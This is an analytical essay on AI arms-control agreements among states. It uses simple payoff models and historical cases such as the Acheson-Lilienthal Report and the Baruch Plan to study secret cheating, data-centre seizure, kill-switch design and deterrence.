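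| Winning is worth | Losing is worth | Chance of catastrophe | *p* must be below | *q* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 10% | 0.74 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.68 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.57 | 86% |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 0.56 | 89% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 0.75 | 51% |

If two rivals are equal, one that secretly breaks the agreement has at least a 0.5 chance of winning (*p*), however good the inspectors are. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and nothing for the loser, the agreement fails whenever winning is worth more than about 2.2 times what a member gets by keeping the agreement.

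Whether inspectors could reach even 52% depends on how much compute the cheat needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. The paper describes hiding a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s as difficult but doesn't rule it out.

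Electricity use would help reveal such a facility. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state might generate the power secretly. The amount of computing that chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, the same amount of computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

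Inspectors can combine satellite images, records from equipment suppliers and tips from whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still expects them to struggle with underwater data centres, other hidden and heavily secured sites, and training spread over many small clusters.

Tampering with declared chips gets riskier the more chips a cheat tampers with. Aarne and Petrie suggest that testers examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a cheat slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance is about 10% with 100 compromised devices and 0.1% with one. Random testing therefore makes it hard to train a forbidden model on tampered chips, but does very little against a thief who needs only one device to extract the weights.

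A member can also cheat without touching anything shared. A state that had promised to share its best model could secretly build a better one and hand over the inferior version. An article in Lawfare raises this problem and proposes a joint US–Chinese AI lab, which would keep both countries at the frontier as long as it remained the best lab in the world. But either country could still try to outdo the joint lab in secret, so *p* matters just as much there.

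Catching a cheat is useful only if the other members can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following government that each decide whether to pause at a public review date. If one advances anyway and the other finds out too late, no later punishment can undo the breakout. Inspections every six months might therefore be adequate while progress is slow but become useless once a member can win within six months.

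### Watching the chips or locking them

Agreements can rely on inspection alone or on chips that enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect the two kinds of agreement to fail in different ways.

If the members only verify what each other's chips are doing, nothing physically stops C from starting a forbidden training run. But A and B should find out quickly and can respond with their own chips, so *p* stays fairly close to 0.5. However, all three can then immediately switch large amounts of unrestricted compute to the dangerous uses they had been avoiding. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start an extremely fast and dangerous race.

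If the chips enforce the rules, C can cheat only by finding a flaw in the enforcement. Its rivals would still be bound by the rules, so *p* could be much higher. If C has to tamper with each chip by hand, its advantage will grow slowly and the others may notice, but a software flaw might free many chips at once.

Some invented numbers show how different the two cases are. Winning is worth 1.5 in both.

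- With verification alone, *p* might be 0.55 and the chance of catastrophe 30%. Cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.58, so nobody should want to try it.
- With enforcement on the chip, a member that has found a flaw might have a *p* of 0.85, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so it pays.

Verification looks more stable here partly because its collapse would be dangerous, which is a poor reason to prefer it if members sometimes miscalculate. If the agreement collapsed into an even race, each member could expect about 0.53 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

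Chips that enforce the rules give members a reason to look for flaws in them, if only to learn whether a rival could have found one. Other members can't easily tell whether a member is doing this research to protect the system or to escape from it. Members might deal with this by searching together and agreeing in advance to fix whatever they find.

An agreement might survive a small violation. In the model, the members can recover as long as the cheater hasn't gained too large an advantage. But if A finds one secret data centre in C's territory, it will wonder how many others there are. Aarne and Petrie suggest that C could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to make up for the mistrust.

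### Would the leader sign?

So far the members have started level. A member that started ahead would have a better than even chance of winning without any agreement, which makes joining less attractive. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance might still join, given plausible values. At the values in their example, it wouldn't, because racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for joining.

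The leader only narrowly prefers to stay out, though. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in six instead of one in ten, or if winning was worth less than about 1.39. Without an agreement, the laggard can expect only 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, so it would gain a lot by joining, even if it gave up 0.1 to bring the leader in.

But a concession that gets the leader to sign may not stop it from cheating later, when it would add a secret head start to its original lead. Suppose that this raises its chance of winning to 90%. Cheating is then worth about 1.22 to the leader, so it will comply only if the agreement is worth more than that. If the laggard gives up 0.25 and the leader gains all of it, the leader has 1.25 and will comply. But the laggard is left with 0.75, which makes cheating more tempting for it. It will now cheat if it thinks its own chance of winning is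 above 0.56, whereas before the concession the threshold was 0.74.

The same arithmetic shows how much each member would give up for verification. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government will give up at most the difference between its payoff from cooperating and its payoff from racing. In Aarne and Petrie's example, that limit is about 0.33 for each of two equal members. When the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the limit is 0.73 for the laggard and zero for the leader.

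Roussel and colleagues point out that a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a state that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A leading state's willingness to stop therefore depends on whether it expects its advantage to survive the pause.

### Paying with technology

A leader could instead share some of its discoveries with the laggard in return for the laggard staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a deal of this kind between two states. The laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they race from then on.

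This arrangement gives the laggard useful technology without the cost of research, and it assures the leader of reaching the most powerful AI first. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one of them is testing new systems. However, they do not share control equally, because the laggard gives up its chance to reach the most powerful AI first in return for a steady supply of less valuable technology.

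In some cases, the deal is easiest to keep when the laggard is so far behind that it has little hope of winning. But when everyday AI advances are valuable enough for the laggard to keep researching regardless, and the stakes of winning are high, the deal holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both states keep the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race. If the leader is three or more ahead, the laggard is no longer enough of a threat, so the leader stops sharing.

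Cash payments can fail to sustain an agreement where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard to do no research, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate.

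Stafford and Trager also look at secret cheating. In one version of the model, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and the leader finds out only if an accident reveals it. Sometimes this ruins the deal, but the deal can survive if the most powerful AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because the laggard could get most of the benefit of that research from the leader anyway. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree that it will hand one over at fixed intervals. That can also work, but the deal can end if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing to hand over, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is hiding one.

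This suggests that, under shared control, a member at risk of being left behind should get continuing access to models or research rather than a single payment at the start. However, the deal relies on a gap that the members may be unable to measure or maintain.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The members are in a stag hunt if Aarne and Petrie's inequality holds and a prisoner's dilemma if it fails. Researchers disagree about which game better describes the AI race.

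*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one, and assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to that country's expected payoff, before counting the extra danger. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of that danger.

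If *c* is 1, a country gets 6 when both keep to the normal pace and 7 when it accelerates alone. Both accelerate and get 5 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so a country does better at the normal pace as long as the other stays there too. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

where *F* and *S* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is the chance that the slower country wins anyway. So despite the title, the model allows for both games.

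Cooperation is easier when the countries choose again each round and can punish cheating by accelerating permanently. Suppose both speeds are equally profitable until AGI arrives. A country then gains by accelerating in secret only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. In the example with *c* at 1, the chance of that would have to be above 50% for cheating to be worthwhile. When AGI is many years away, a cheating country would have little chance of winning before the other caught up. Cheating becomes more tempting as AGI gets closer, so an agreement could work for years and then fail when it matters most. Faster detection helps because it shortens the time a cheating country races alone.

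*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a modest risk of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt. If your rival has stopped, building alone could bring you victory or disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the two balance exactly at a 10% risk, and above that you would rather not build. The essay notes that several heads of AI companies have put the risk around that level, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who estimated it at 10% or more.

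This is the same threshold as 1 − 1/*W* in Aarne and Petrie's model. The essay's figure is 10% and their example's is 33% because the two value winning differently. In their example *W* is 1.5, so winning adds 0.5 to what a state has and catastrophe takes away 1, which makes the loss only twice the size of the gain. The essay also assumes that a lone builder always finishes first. If inspectors could catch the builder in time, an agreement would hold at lower levels of risk.

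Katzke and Futerman get to a stag hunt another way in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the usual reason for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, racing defeats itself:

- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished.
- An AI able to overpower the armies of great powers would be a threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and racing would leave less time to prevent that.
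- The few people in charge of a controlled system could overpower their own country's institutions. An American project meant to defend democracy might end it.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to race purely out of fear. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, which amounts to putting *W* near 1. At that value, almost any risk of catastrophe makes cheating a bad idea. A state that wanted to dominate the others would value winning much more, and might accept all three dangers. It is also unclear how well the argument applies to companies, which don't usually expect military attacks from rivals.

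*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that each side cares only about its capability relative to its rival's, so pausing always looks like a loss. But the model leaves the possibility of catastrophe out of what each side is trying to maximise, so it can't show that a country worried about catastrophe would still race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe in its model and finds that the catastrophe's size doesn't affect when a player deploys AGI. In the model, if A waits, its rival B goes ahead anyway. Waiting doesn't reduce the danger, so the danger gives A no reason to wait. This is a serious problem for a developer thinking of stopping alone, but less of one for a working agreement, in which A's restraint keeps B from racing.

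Whether a member would gain by cheating in secret depends, as it did for Roussel and colleagues, on how that member weighs victory against catastrophe, and members of the same agreement may weigh them differently. If A values winning at 1.2 and C values it at 2.5, A may be in a stag hunt while C is always tempted to cheat.

### How sure does each member have to be?

A stag hunt depends on trust, so the essay on the prisoner's dilemma treats verification and assurance as the hard part. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the "assurance dilemma".

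Aarne and Petrie's example can be used to work out how sure a member must be that the other is honest before complying is the better choice. Suppose *p* is 0.7, just within the limit of 0.74, and the race is even if both cheat. If B is honest, A gets 1 by complying and about 0.95 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets about 0.41 by complying and 0.68 by cheating. Complying leaves A slightly better off in the first case and much worse off in the second, so A does better by complying only if it is at least 83% sure that B is honest. If better detection lowers *p* to 0.55, A needs to be only 21% sure.

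So Katzke and Futerman are right that verification can be far from perfect, as long as cheating gives only a small advantage. When *p* is near its limit, a false alarm could end an agreement that neither side wanted to break.

Inspectors who check whether a rival is complying may also learn how capable it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this knowledge can reduce or increase the danger of a race between states. The states compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners on safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. An earlier draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covers races between companies as well as states. It finds that openness is the more dangerous option only when a small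 lead is very likely to decide the race.

If members of an agreement learn that they are about level, cheating should become less attractive because neither has much of a head start. But a member that learns it is far ahead may decide that it no longer needs the agreement.

Inspections can also expose military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence may be easier to monitor than AI in general, since its development would stand out from civilian work and nobody would yet depend on it. They suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military computers.

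## What would stop a member from seizing the facilities it hosts?

Inspections help against secret cheating, but a seizure happens in plain view. If member B hosts the shared data centre, the other members need some reason beyond B's promise to think it won't take the facility. B may be sincere when it signs, but it can't guarantee how it will behave once the project has succeeded and the most powerful AI in the world is running on its territory.

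### Promises that success makes worthless

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how it can lead to war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. Suppose one of two states is about to become stronger. Both would be better off with some peaceful division of what they are disputing than with a war, but once the rising state is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can hold it to the old terms. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

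Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the shift in power has to be. In his model, two states divide a benefit in each period, and either can fight to take all of it for good. Fighting destroys a fraction *L* of the benefit. After the first period, the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both states are patient, the declining state prefers to fight at once when

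Δ(1 − *L*) > *L*

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a fight over the project, and the fight would destroy a fifth of its value. If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of that value. If the project's success would raise B's chance of winning to 90%, B could later expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by force and wouldn't settle for less. Waiting would then leave A with at most 0.28, so A does better to fight now. If B's chance would rise only to 70%, A could still expect up to 0.44 by waiting, so it will wait. The break-even point is a rise of 25 percentage points, to 75%.

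The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In a shared project, A could act early by taking a milder step than war, such as withdrawing its chips or refusing to approve the last training run. The agreement may therefore collapse shortly before the project succeeds, even if B has kept every promise.

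Fearon and Powell both write about states. Companies in one country are subject to its courts, so the argument applies to them mainly when one of them expects to gain something that a court couldn't take back.

Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms, it wouldn't need to fight now. A kill switch is meant to provide that commitment. If A knows it can still disable the chips afterwards, it can accept the project's success.

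### When would seizure pay?

A simple inequality can show what B has to weigh. It is an invented illustration, and neither Fearon nor Powell uses it. Let *V* be the value of the shared project and *s* the share of it that B receives. B gains by seizing the facilities when

*q* × *f* × *g* × *V* − punishment > *sV*

Here *q* is the chance that the seizure succeeds, *f* is the fraction of the project's assets that B can use afterwards, and *g* is how many times more valuable those assets become when B controls them alone. B gets nothing if the seizure fails.

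In the Intelsat-style plan described earlier, the US would hold 52% of the equity and host half of the data centres, so *s* is 0.52 and *f* is 0.5. Suppose a seizure has a 90% chance of success. If sole control adds nothing (*g* = 1), seizure is worth 0.45*V*, which is less than the 0.52*V* the US already has. If sole control doubles the value of the assets (*g* = 2), seizure is worth 0.90*V*, and the US gains from it unless its losses from punishment exceed 0.38*V*. Without punishment, the US gains from seizure once *g* exceeds about 1.16.

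Early on, *g* may well be below 1, because a host that seized the data centres would lose its partners' money and engineers and gain little. Once AI does most of the research, *g* could rise steeply, because the host would need its partners less and sole control might give it a lead that nobody could close. An agreement that had been safe for years could then become unsafe within months, even if its terms and members stayed the same.

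B might only have to threaten seizure. If seizure would be worth 0.8*V* to B after punishment, B can demand 80% of the proceeds. Fearon's rising state similarly uses its new strength to get better terms. But if *g* is above about 2.2 and there is no punishment, seizure is worth more to B than the whole shared project, so even a 100% share wouldn't satisfy it.

### Leaving the host with less to take

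Members can reduce *f* by spreading out the data centres, fitting kill switches or dividing the weights.

Spreading out the data centres limits what any one host can seize. If the US kept its 52% share but hosted only a quarter of the chips, *g* would have to exceed 2.3 before the US gained by seizing them. The tipping point is *s*/(*qf*), so seizure is most tempting to a member that hosts much more than it owns. With three equal members who each host a third, *f* and *s* are equal, so the tipping point is only about 1.11. However, spreading the sites also affects *g*. If B seizes its third, A and C still have the other two thirds, so B controls much less of the world's frontier AI than if it had hosted everything.

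A kill switch helps only if it works before the host can disable it. If it has a 60% chance of doing so, the average value of *f* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and at *g* = 2 a seizure is worth 0.36*V*, so B no longer gains by it. The more valuable sole control becomes, the more reliable the switch has to be. It needs a success rate of at least 42% if *g* is 2, 77% if *g* is 5 and 88% if *g* is 10. If the switch works by letting licences expire, B can seize the facilities just after a renewal, when it has the most time to attack the locks.

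Dividing the weights leaves B with chips but no model. That would badly hurt a host that can't train another one, but B probably has engineers who worked on the project and know how they trained the model. If the original run took three months on all the chips, B could repeat it on half of them in about six. Losing the weights would then delay B by some months, whereas losing the chips would stop it from running or retraining the model. Dividing the stored weights also doesn't protect a model that is already running when B seizes the building.

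B may also have chips elsewhere. A government that had just broken the agreement could train frontier models in commercial data centres on its territory. This raises the effective value of *f*, and a kill switch that covers only the project's chips can't undo the increase.

### Plants in everyone's backyard

The oldest detailed answer to the hosting problem is a US State Department committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run everything that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material and research on explosives. Countries could carry out safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence.

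The Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory, and the committee didn't think the Authority could defend them. It expected any United Nations guard to be "little more than a token" against the host's army. It proposed writing a "strategic balance" into the Authority's charter, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. At the time, the known plants were all in the United States, so other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

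To make the plants less useful to a country that seized them, the committee also recommended small stockpiles, designs that were hard to convert to military use and, where possible, "denatured" material that was unsuitable for bombs. It estimated that after a seizure, a country would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to have much influence on a war, which would give the others time to prepare.

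They would also know what they were preparing for. The plan would make it illegal for a country to mine uranium or build a separation plant for any purpose, so a violator couldn't claim peaceful motives, and a seizure would show its intent even more clearly.

In the inequality, small stockpiles and safer designs lower *f*, and balanced sites keep *g* down. Members of an AI project could copy the balance between sites fairly directly, but they probably couldn't copy the delay. A country that seized an atomic plant would still have to produce the material and build the bombs, whereas one that seized a data centre might find the finished model already running.

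Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) identify another difference in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these proposals written for GovAI. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate securely, but AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. Other countries with comparable nuclear plants could have built enough bombs to deter an attack, but having comparable data centres might not be enough if B can use its own slightly better and keep pulling ahead.

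Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the committee believed denaturing would work, but it turned out to be technically impossible. One safeguard against seizure therefore depended on a scientific mistake, which is a good reason to be cautious about relying on chip locks that nobody has tested against a major state.

The plan was weakest during the transition. The United States would keep its plants and bombs while the Authority gradually built facilities elsewhere. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down in the meantime, their country would be "in a favorable position". The Soviet Union faced a commitment problem, because it would have to open itself to the Authority long before it knew whether the United States would carry out the later stages.

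### Punishment in place of balance

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made several changes to it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the main ones were:

- The Security Council's permanent members would lose their veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face punishment, possibly including atomic attack. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment".
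- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would reveal Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much in return.
- Private industry would do the mining and refining, leaving a smaller role for the Authority.

Baruch relied less on reducing *f* and *g* than on making punishment harsher. But only the United States had atomic bombs, so it could punish the Soviet Union, and no country could punish it the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of the plan's stages a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could withdraw partway through and lose little.

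The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The plan kept the Security Council veto and left each country to set the penalties for violations in its own law. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, describes a deadlock in which the United States wanted agreement on control before it reduced its arsenal, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious negotiations.

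Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported at the time that delegates also privately criticised Baruch's attack on the veto as "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions amounted to a veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

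We can't know from this whether balanced hosting would have prevented a seizure, because nobody built the plants. The proposal also had many other problems. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", citing growing mistrust, conflicting global interests and the propaganda value both governments saw in the talks. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, if a plan preserves the strongest host's advantage until the final stage, its rivals have a good reason to refuse the first stage.

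### Balance the chips before releasing the weights

A host can make itself easier to trust by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to do this to avoid being attacked. His example is "compensation" in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. For an AI project, this could mean building the next data centre in A's territory before expanding the one in B's.

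The risk of a fight depends on how much each concession shifts power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if one causes a sudden jump, for instance because it includes a mountain pass. Powell finds that if fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, only a fairly large jump is sure to cause a war. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, war is certain only when the jump is at least 25 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

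Members can move chips between countries in small batches, but a member goes from having no usable copy of the weights to having a complete one in a single step. If Powell's reasoning carries over, members should roughly balance the chips between countries before anyone decrypts a model that could change who would win a fight.

### Who should hold the kill switch?

The token guard of 1946 couldn't have held off a host's army, but a kill switch only has to stop the chips. However, it would work just as well against a host that had done nothing wrong. A member that could halt every data centre could threaten to do so unless the others gave it more money, changed the model or dropped an unrelated trade dispute.

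However, A has less reason to halt the project while B is running it honestly than after B has seized it. After a seizure, A has already lost its share, so it loses little more by using the switch, apart from whatever B does in revenge. Halting an honestly run project would throw away A's own share along with everyone else's, so A's threat to do it is harder to believe if A has a large stake. In the Intelsat-style plan, the eight founders other than the US share 15% of the equity, or less than 2% each. If each had its own switch, any one of them could threaten to halt the whole project while risking very little. Giving switch holders larger shares would make extortion less attractive.

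The other option is to require several members to act together. Suppose eight members, not including the host, hold switches and decide independently whether to use them. Each has a 50% chance of responding in time to a real seizure and a 1% chance each year of trying to halt the project for a bad reason. These numbers are invented.

| Members needed to stop the chips | Chance of stopping a seizure | Chance of a wrongful halt each year |
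|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 63.7% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 6 | 14.5% | Practically zero |

Requiring two members to agree before using the switch, rather than one, prevents nearly all the wrongful halts and hardly weakens the defence against seizure. Requiring six would leave the switch almost useless against a real seizure. In practice, the members wouldn't be fully independent, since one false alarm could frighten several of them and a powerful host could threaten them all at once.

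The choice is much harder with three members. If B is the host, only A and C can stop it. With the same 50% chance for each, a switch that either can use stops a seizure 75% of the time, and one that needs both stops it 25% of the time. In the earlier example with *g* = 2, the one-member switch cuts the value of seizure from 0.90*V* to about 0.23*V*. The two-member switch cuts it only to about 0.68*V*, which is still more than B's share of 0.52*V*. B could also offer C a small part of the seized project in return for not acting, and C might accept because it would otherwise get nothing.

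So a project with three members may need a one-member switch to deter seizure, even though this is the easiest kind to abuse. The designers could reduce the damage from abuse by restricting what the switch can do. Under Forethought's milder version, each founder could destroy only its own chips, but that threat may be too weak to deter the host. If the eight smaller founders owned 15% of the chips, and all of those chips were in the US, destroying them would reduce *f* from 0.5 to 0.35. Seizure would still be worth 0.63*V* at *g* = 2.

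A switch could instead return the chips to the baseline ruleset described earlier, so that only approved jobs could run. Because the host could still run those jobs after a seizure, this switch would be a weaker deterrent, but also a weaker tool for extortion.

The members also have to decide who builds the switch. Aarne and Petrie consider having each bloc make the protective casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing that its rival couldn't open. They don't think this would work for the processor that checks the licences, because the bloc that designed it could add a hidden flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips. That bloc could then use the switch alone, even if the switch officially needed several signatures.

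## Would the ability to strike back deter an attack?

A kill switch discourages seizure by leaving the host with less to gain. Nuclear states rely on a harsher deterrent, the ability to retaliate after being attacked (second-strike capacity). Members of a shared-control agreement might want a similar deterrent against a rival that attacks their data centres, but it isn't obvious what they would strike back with.

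### When a first strike pays

Suppose state A is considering a surprise attack to destroy state B's nuclear weapons. Peace is worth 1 to A, and disarming B is worth *W*. If the attack fails, B retaliates and leaves A with −*R*. If A's chance of disarming B is *q*, A gains by attacking when

*qW* − (1 − *q*)*R* > 1

Suppose *W* is 2 and *R* is 20. (All the numbers here are invented.)

- If B hides most of its weapons on submarines, A might have a 10% chance of destroying them all. Attacking is then worth 0.2 − 18 = −17.8, so A should leave B alone.
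- If B keeps its weapons at a few known bases, A's chance might be 97%. Attacking is then worth 1.94 − 0.6 = 1.34, which is better than peace.

B could have the same number of weapons in both cases. Its protection comes from the ones that A can't destroy.

Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of success that A needs, which is (1 + *R*)/(*W* + *R*).

| Disarming B is worth | Retaliation leaves A with | A attacks if its chance of success is above |
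|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | −5 | 86% |
| 2 | −20 | 95% |
| 10 | −20 | 70% |

The threat of terrible retaliation deters a state with modest ambitions from nearly any attack. A state that valued victory more highly, at 10, would risk the same retaliation even at much worse odds.

### Attacking because the other side might

That calculation assumes that A gets 1 by waiting, but A gets less if B might strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how much suspicion would make an attack worthwhile. His *critical risk* is the chance of being attacked at which a state would do equally well by waiting or by striking first:

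critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

Suppose A has a 90% chance of disarming B. Attacking is worth 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 to A and peace is worth 1, so A would much rather have peace. But if being struck first would leave A with −20, its critical risk is only 1.2/21, or about 6%, so A would attack if it thought B was more than 6% likely to strike. If B had the hidden submarines, the critical risk would be about 90%, and A could ignore most alarms.

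Ellsberg argued against putting unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them without warning, so they would add little to the retaliation it would face if it attacked. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so the Soviet Union would attack on a weaker suspicion that one was coming. A single huge data centre that ran a state's cyberweapons could have the same effect, because it would be useful for striking first and easy to destroy.

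If both sides are vulnerable, each also has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether such fears could drive two calculating states into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other will. Schelling points out that partners face the same problem if each could run off with their joint assets, as members who share compute could.

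In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once they get nothing. Each side also has some chance *P* of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. Waiting is the better choice only if the rival's *P* is below a limit:

*P* < 1 − *h*

If *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If *h* is 0.9, each side can tolerate only a 10% chance, even though both still prefer peace to a successful attack.

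Between calculating players, the fears don't build on each other gradually, although Schelling expected them to. If both know that *P* is below the limit, neither has anything to fear beyond *P*. If *P* is above the limit for one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

Warning systems can cause a gradual spiral. A state that feels threatened may set its system to react to weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms and gives its rival more reason to feel threatened. A kill switch that fired automatically at signs of a seizure would have the same fault.

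Each side can make both safer by limiting its own ability to surprise the other. If only a fraction *Q* of attacks achieve surprise, the limit becomes 1 − *Qh*. With *h* at 0.9, cutting *Q* from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 10% to 55%. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A rich member of a compute agreement might likewise gain by paying for a poorer member's inspectors, even if those inspectors watch the rich member.

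### What would B strike back with?

A nuclear first strike is aimed at the weapons the victim would use to retaliate. An attack on a data centre leaves those weapons alone, so B can retaliate whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose that A loses nothing by failing, apart from any retaliation. A then gains by attacking when

*q*(*W* − 1) > *T*

*T* is the loss A expects from retaliation, after allowing for the chance that B can't identify the attacker or decides not to respond. If *q* is 80% and *W* is 2, the left side is 0.8. A nuclear response that would inflict a loss of 20 deters A if A thinks the response is more than 4% likely. If the loss would be only 1, A has to think the response is more than 80% likely.

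The severe threat is hard to make believable. Karl Mueller examines this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would be a large and obvious act of war, and Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may do much to discourage it. But he is certain that an attack could be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold for a nuclear response lies. If B announced it, the threat would be more credible, but A could then safely do anything just short of it.

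Conventional retaliation, such as a missile strike on A's data centres, is a more believable threat, but Mueller doubts that damaging the attacker's AI industry would be enough. A state that is losing the race might willingly give up its own data centres to destroy the leader's. B would have to threaten something A values more, and that could start a wider war. Cyber retaliation is cheaper and less likely to escalate, but A may not fear it much. If B's best cyberweapons are AI systems, A's attack may also have destroyed the chips they run on.

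B also has to know who attacked it. Mueller notes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but sabotage, hacking and assassination are much easier to hide. A state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, though an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

Desperation weakens all of these threats. If A expects to lose the race, waiting might be worth only 0.3 to it instead of 1. An attack then offers a gain of 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, and the nuclear response must be about 7% likely to deter it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which went to war because its leaders found the alternative so bleak. He therefore treats reassurance as part of deterrence. A guaranteed share of the project would make waiting more attractive to A without any threat from B.

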